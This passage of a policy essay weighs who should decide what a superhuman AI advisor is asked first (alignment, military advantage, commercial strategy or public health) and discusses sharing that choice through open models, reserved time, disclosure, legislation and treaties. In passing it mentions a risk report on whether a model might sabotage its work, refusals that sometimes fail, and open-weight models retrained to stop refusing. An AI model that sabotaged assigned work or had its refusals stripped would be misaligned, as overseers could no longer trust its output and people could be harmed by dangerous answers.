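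Lifland has a different worry, that the American lead over China is far shorter than the time alignment needs. If so, Aschenbrenner's bargain would be impossible, because no achievable lead would give enough time. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The White House moved a little in this direction in September, when it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes.

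Military use of AI may also cause harm long before anyone gains dominance. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, flagged the industry's turn towards military work as an emerging risk.

### Commercial strategy

At a public interview in May 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had no revenue and no plan for getting any. He said he had made investors a soft promise that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, he said he really believed it. TechCrunch published the exchange in *Sam Altman's leap of faith* (2019).

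Altman said that one of the first questions he would put to a superhuman AI was how to earn a return for OpenAI's investors. OpenAI found paying customers well before it had such an AI, but his reasoning still applies. Someone has to pay for the computers before anyone can ask an AI about alignment or tuberculosis, and the people who pay expect something in return.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). No charity has ever offered an AI laboratory money on that scale, and governments would want to choose the questions in return for it.

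Amodei adds that commercial success gives a careful company influence, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that it was why they chose Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He says this works best if Anthropic is ahead, but also that the company has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some of the wealth may go directly to the public. In October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic set aside 5% of its shares, which will be worth more if the company does well.

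Cotra's interview contains what may be a better argument for commerce, although she wasn't defending it. A company that needs revenue has to sell its models, and if its competitors are close behind, it has to sell good ones. Investors expecting profits would be unhappy if it kept its best system to itself. A developer that didn't need customers could keep its best AI secret and use it to build a better one. So the trade ministry could say that the pursuit of profit forces companies to let other people ask questions.

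The objection is that whoever pays also influences what the AI works on. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a race for market share and investors' money among companies with few restraints is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning this race, had had two profitable quarters, and claimed that its products could address a $30 trillion market.

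By November the company's finances were less comfortable. According to Fortune, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it took in. A research lead at either company who wanted to spend a month of computing time on tuberculosis would be competing with work that might help pay those bills.

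Customers don't make up the shortfall, because people buy little protection against shared dangers. Cotra notes that society spends only a small part of its income on biodefence and cyber defence, and expects a similarly small share of AI labour to go to them. This can happen without greed, because each customer asks for help with a contract or a piece of software, and no single customer has a reason to pay for everyone's safety.

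Amodei's hope of leading by example has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to build superintelligence to set a good example draws others into the race to build it as well as the race to set a good example. This would be worthwhile only if the example were good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards still fall far short.

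Gan's model suggests that revenue and safety conflict only in part, because a company can take computing power for safety from its research on making AI more capable instead of from its customers. This delays better models. But in the scenario, halving that research's share of computing power slows progress by only about 29%, since doubling the computing power less than doubles the number of discoveries.

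Whether taking computing power from customers or from research harms customers less depends mainly on whether the company could switch its research computers to serving customers once the research was finished. If it could, delaying the research would harm customers a lot, and the company would do better to take the computing power from customers now. If it couldn't, it would do better to slow the research. But the larger the share of computing power that research already takes, the less a cut delays it. Above about 64%, slowing research harms customers less in either case. Gan calculates from one leading company's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing costs went on things other than paying customers.

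If that is right, such a company could pay for much more safety work without taking anything from its current customers, though it would build the next model somewhat more slowly. The trade ministry is right that revenue pays for everything, but that doesn't mean most of it has to go to capability research.

### Public welfare

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asked what would happen if people could use millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He guessed that biologists could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers. For poor countries, his dream scenario was economic growth of 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, an economy would be more than six times larger after a decade.

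Amodei still held the medical part of this view in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that he is impatient partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

The World Health Organization's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2025* estimates that tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, or about 100,000 a month. If the imaginary board puts the health ministry's question last instead of first, the answer arrives three months later. If the programme would eventually end the disease, and deaths would otherwise stay level, that delay would lead to about 300,000 more deaths.

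That total doesn't depend on how fast the programme works. If it took ten years to reduce deaths to zero, starting three months late would delay the whole decline by three months, and the same 300,000 deaths would be spread across the decade. The total would be lower if deaths were going to fall anyway, or if the programme achieved only part of the expected reduction.

The safety institute could accept this figure and still ask to go first. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 300,000 deaths are equivalent, on average, to a 0.004% chance of everyone dying. If three months of alignment research reduced the risk of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save more lives on average than the 300,000 lost. But nobody knows how much three months of research would reduce the risk, and the 300,000 deaths are far less speculative.

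Nick Bostrom makes a more formal case for hurry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that if only the interests of existing people count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The pause would be for safety, so his argument still allows the safety institute to ask its questions before the health ministry does.

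A more practical objection is that the sick may need something other than advice. Doctors have for decades had drugs that cure most cases of tuberculosis, but people still die because nobody diagnoses them, or because a clinic is too far away or runs out of medicine. Amodei acknowledged much of this in 2024. He expected clinical trials, the speed of experiments and human institutions to limit what intelligence could do, and he was less confident about poverty than about biology.

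The health ministry could reply that slow delivery is a reason to start early. If building clinics takes five years, an answer this month is more useful than the same answer in the spring. An advisor might also help with delivery, by working out where to send mobile X-ray machines or how to shorten a six-month course of pills. But this reply supports starting work that people already know how to do, such as building clinics, which a government can do without asking a superhuman advisor.

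### Comparing the four

The board would want to know what it could undo if it chose badly, who would benefit from the first answer, and whether that answer would make the other three requests easier.

| First use | If the choice was wrong | Who gains first | Effect on the other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and defence | Mostly recoverable, but safety methods that also make AI more capable can't be withdrawn | Everyone exposed to the danger, and the company that does the work | Makes later answers more trustworthy |
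| Military advantage | A rival's reaction may be impossible to reverse | One country and its allies | Protects them if a rival was about to dominate, and otherwise may start an arms race |
| Commercial strategy | Recoverable at first, harder once debts and contracts build up | Shareholders and paying customers | Pays for them, but favours the ones that sell |
| Public welfare | Mostly recoverable | Patients and poor people, if someone delivers the help | Helps a little, by showing whether the advisor's plans work |

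Starting with alignment would arguably do the most to make the other priorities easier, but only if misalignment is a real possibility and AI can do useful work on it. If people already had good reason to trust the AI, there would be less reason to ask it about alignment before tuberculosis, but no less reason to ask before anyone built its successor. Asking for military help first is most valuable if a rival is very close to a decisive lead; otherwise, it may create the danger it is meant to prevent.

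The board could also put more than one of these competing priorities first. If machine time soon becomes plentiful, it can run several inquiries at once, and a tuberculosis programme and an alignment method would mostly need different people. Commercial work will continue in any case, because customers are paying for it. The submarine plan is harder to combine with the others, because a rival that learned of it might start an arms race that left both countries with less time for alignment and less money for clinics. Unless the rival was within months of a decisive lead, the board would probably lose little by asking the safety institute's and the health ministry's questions together and making the defence ministry wait.

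## Ways to share or limit the choice

Nobody could make the board follow this advice. If it asked about submarines first, people who wanted an end to tuberculosis would need another advisor, a turn with the board's, or some way to restrict what the board did. Each remedy affects a different part of the director's power. Publishing the board's prompts, for example, would let outsiders see which questions it had skipped, but wouldn't get them asked.

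### How far behind the alternatives are

Competition makes it easier to ask elsewhere when one company refuses a question. In late 2026, a paying customer whom one leading AI company turned away could probably get a similar answer from another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a general capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was about three points behind.

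Open-weight models share the choice more widely, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computers can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a public proprietary model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a typical lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

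The lag varies by subject. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. A government under cyberattack could not wait that long for a comparable answer, though a health ministry planning a ten-year programme easily could.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lead of 4.4 months they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time halved, the same lead would correspond to tasks three times as long.

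All these figures compare models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for six months before selling it, an open model that matched it three months after it went on sale would be nine months behind the company's own staff. If the company never sold the model, outsiders might not know how far behind they were.

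Keeping models internal would probably also slow down developers who are behind. They can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, but only if they can get those answers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants to crack down on distillation to keep China from catching up. There may be good security reasons for this, but if it worked, everyone who relies on Chinese open-weight models would have to wait longer for one that could answer the same questions.

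A public body can also build its own model. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Such a model doesn't have to match the leading model to be useful, because many questions may be neglected for lack of customers rather than because they are hard.

### Taking turns with the same advisor

Outsiders need time on the leader's advisor if no comparable one exists. Astronomers have shared scarce instruments this way for decades. Committees of astronomers rank proposals for most of the Hubble Space Telescope's observing time, while the director of the institute that runs its science programme can allocate up to 10%. In 1995 the director, Robert Williams, used his share to observe an apparently empty patch of sky, although some prominent colleagues had advised against it. The image showed about 3,000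 galaxies.

An AI company could reverse these proportions, keeping 90% of its best model's time for itself and letting an outside committee allocate the rest. The committee could then put a question about tuberculosis to the model without the board's approval.

A company could honour a promise of 10% with last year's model, or with computer time at night, when demand is low. The promise would have to cover the company's strongest model, even if it is unreleased, and guarantee the same priority as the company's own work. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to alignment and did not keep the pledge, which suggests that someone outside the company should also be able to check that the promise is kept.

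Reserved time does little to control the order of the board's own questions or when it stops asking. The cabinet could have the ministries draw lots for the first turn and then rotate. It could also let any minister insist on a follow-up question before a vote, so that the board can't end the questioning alone. In the earlier example, the board stopped as soon as the cabinet was willing to buy its programme. A finance minister with this right could have kept the inquiry going until the facts were clear. The cabinet would then have bought the programme 50% of the time instead of 75%, and only when the threat was real. This right helps only if some minister wants the next answer and knows enough to ask for it.

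Letting the public choose has been tried less. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. These experiments suggest that a company can turn many people's opinions into guidance it can use, but they concerned an AI's character, which applies to every user. No leading company seems to have let a representative public panel decide what its best model should work on next.

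A panel may well find it harder to choose priorities than to decide how a chatbot should behave. Most people can judge whether a chatbot should give blunt advice, but few know whether another month of the AI's time would achieve more on tuberculosis than on malaria. A panel could instead divide the time between broad aims, such as health and security, and leave the individual questions to specialists. The specialists would have some power over the agenda, but less than a single board has now.

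### What sharing would cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. A committee that takes three months to allocate time would take as long as the best open-weight models need to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to a century in which people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Most committees would get little done in that time. For the health ministry, each month of discussion that delayed an effective programme could mean about 100,000 more deaths.

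Deciding quickly also has dangers. The same paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that his brother's advisers would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course in the Cuban Missile Crisis if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Reserved time avoids some of the conflict between haste and delay, because the board can start on its own questions while the committee is still arguing about the rest. Delay is a bigger problem if every question needs everyone's consent.

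Sharing the choice also makes leaks more likely. If a government asks about a rival's submarines, a committee member who sees the question knows something the rival would pay to learn. Even a harmless question can be valuable to others. OpenAI, for example, tried a set of mathematics problems because it had heard a rumour about other people's work on them. Separate queues would help, since only people with clearance would see the defence ministry's questions. But a board could then label an embarrassing question "defence" to hide it from the health minister.

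Interest groups would compete for any time set aside for the public. A patients' association in a rich country can hire scientists to write an excellent proposal, while people with tuberculosis in a poor district probably can't. The committee might then favour the same diseases as the market. Choosing by lot among proposals that meet a basic standard, as some research funders already do, would reduce the advantage of a polished application, but it would also give a mediocre question the same chance as an outstanding one.

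The strongest reason not to let outsiders choose questions is that some of them would ask for help making weapons. A model specification can require the AI to refuse, but refusals sometimes fail, and a superhuman answer about a virus could do far more harm than a superhuman mathematical proof. A company could have staff screen outsiders' questions, but if the screeners could also reject a question for being unimportant or bad for business, the company would have taken back the power it had given away. The screeners would need a short list of permitted reasons for rejecting questions, and someone independent would need to hear appeals.

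Open-weight models are harder to protect in this way because users can retrain them to stop refusing, and the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. The lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity hurts a small country that needs defensive advice, but it also gives companies with stronger models some time to find and fix flaws before everyone can look for them. Competition and sharing are therefore safer for questions about tuberculosis drugs than for questions about breaking into power stations, and the rules for the two should probably differ.

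### Records of what the advisor was asked

Disclosure limits the part of the director's power that depends on nobody noticing how it is used. If the board had to publish the requests it received and the ones it investigated, the health ministry could show that it had been at the bottom of the queue for a year. The mathematicians sought similar disclosure for a single field when they asked for prompts, costs and failures.

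Companies already publish a good deal about the dangers of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI. The report is organised around ways the models could cause a catastrophe, so a reader could learn how likely Anthropic thinks a model is to sabotage its work without learning what that work is. But a company that monitors internal use presumably keeps many of the records needed to compile a list of questions.

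In September, Amodei acknowledged that with such reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He gave this as a reason to have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some.

Their job is to examine safety practices and risk controls. If it were slightly wider, they could also check how the company divides its best model's time. For example, they might confirm that 40% went to building the next model and 1% to medicine, without revealing any prompts. Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week. Outsiders would learn much more about what the company was neglecting from a regular breakdown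 by subject that covered the strongest unreleased model.

Even a perfect record wouldn't show what the board would have learned if it had kept asking questions instead of stopping at a convenient moment. The record helps if someone else can then ask the question the board didn't.

### What the laws reach

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its effects, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. A company that used its best model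 only to plan how to capture the battery market might have no such risk to report.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company has put on the market. Its preamble excludes models that a developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. California's law therefore covers internal use more clearly than Europe's does, but both laws are about the harm a model might do, so they don't address the good that might come from asking it a different question.

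Amodei's November plan has much the same gap. He would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step if the danger was unacceptable. The plan's only limit on what a model may work on is that a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days.

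During that period, the company can't ask its newest model the most self-serving question, "How do we build a better AI?" It can ask about anything else, which leaves more computing time for problems such as alignment and tuberculosis. If a company produced a new generation every six months, a 14-day period would cover about 8% of the time and a 90-day period about half. However, the company's older models could continue the research in the meantime, and the plan wouldn't require it to use the new model for anything in particular.

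Congress has three main proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| Proposal | When testing or approval applies | Limits on what AI works on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test models before internal or external use | Regulator could require human oversight of AI research and limit the growth of capabilities |
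| MONITOR Act | Regulator must approve a model before release | No general power over the choice of tasks |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | No general power over the choice of tasks |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and think it would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. That would limit one use, but most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. The press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, but doesn't mention who should choose the models' work.

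A rule that covers only release could give the director more power, since a company that couldn't sell a model could still use it internally. Requiring tests before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, at least stops a company from avoiding the rule by keeping the model to itself.

None of the bills would require a company to reserve time for outsiders. A licensing system would be a natural place for such a requirement, since governments have often made broadcasters carry some public-interest programming in return for a licence. A state could also try it first, since none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER bill aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

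The companies will try to influence any law that passes. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, arguing that it served the company's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later Amodei was calling for government power to block releases, so the draft may not reflect what the company would accept now. But requiring a company to give away a tenth of its best model's time would cost it far more than requiring it to write reports, and would probably meet more resistance.

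### A task force without legal powers

President Trump has taken a less formal approach. In early October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. The force has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Six signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had just agreed to a one-page safety accord that carries no penalties.

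The Force has 120 days to develop recommendations, and has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rigid rules could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards could rival ordinary government oversight, because they would have serious consequences under securities law. A company might well face penalties under that law for misleading its investors about an audit, but investors have little reason to complain if a model works on batteries instead of tuberculosis.

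The four leaders run national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the government's personnel office. None of them runs a health or science agency, so if the Force ever began to influence what the strongest models worked on, the Pentagon would be represented but the health department would not.

### Employees who can refuse

Company staff may currently have more influence than the task force. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives and helping to shape policy at OpenAI and other companies. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an executive who drives them away may lose them to a rival.

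OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes its policies to what it sees in its own technology, so it is hard to tell how much difference the staff made. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which comes closer to influencing what Anthropic's models do.

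These are mostly disputes about politics and safety. Researchers who refuse to work on a military contract can stop a question from being asked, but they can't get another one asked unless they also have their own computing time. They must also know what their colleagues are asking. OpenAI fired three employees the day before Curi's article appeared, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, staff who fear dismissal may be slower to tell outsiders about a badly chosen project.

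Employees are also an odd group to represent the public. Many own shares in the company, and few are likely to have worked in a tuberculosis clinic. Their bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace. As AI does more of the research, a company will lose less if a researcher leaves, so this check could weaken as the advisor becomes more powerful.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Rivals could agree to share the choice before any of them knows who will have the best advisor. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. They also argue that most parties should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. The two are equal on average, but the first fifth would go to the things each party wants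 most.

Suppose five equally matched rivals each value getting everything at 100 and getting a fifth at 45. Competing for everything is worth 20 to each of them, so an agreement to share equally more than doubles what each can expect. But a rival that believed it had a 60% chance of winning would value competing at 60 and refuse to sign. At these values, the agreement appeals only to rivals that put their chances below 45%.

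The near-tie at the top of Epoch's index suggests late 2026 may be a reasonable time to negotiate. But each company knows how good its own unreleased models are and can only guess about the others'. Several could believe they are well ahead and refuse to negotiate.

Enforcement is a harder problem. Once one party has won, keeping its promise is worth 45 and breaking it is worth 100. The others will take this into account when they decide whether to sign. If signing has no downside, they may as well do it. But suppose complying slows a party's own work, so that its chance of winning falls from 20% to 10% if the agreement collapses. Signing is then worthwhile only if the agreement is at least 29% likely to hold, since 0.29 × 45 + 0.71 × 10 is about 20. A company that remembers OpenAI's unkept computing pledge might reasonably doubt that the chance is even that high, unless something other than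 goodwill made the winner keep its promise.

An agreement to share questions might be easier to enforce than one to share wealth. The partners would receive answers every week, so they would notice at once if the answers stopped, perhaps while they could still respond. They might not notice if the leader gave them a weaker model, so they would need evaluators inside the company. Spreading data centres and chip production across several countries, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for other reasons, would give the partners something to withhold if the leader broke the agreement.

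Each partner could also hold a copy of the advisor and run it on its own computers. The leader could then not cut partners off from the model they already had, though it could still refuse to share the next one. But thieves would have five places to break into instead of one, and a partner could use its copy to ask about weapons without the others knowing.
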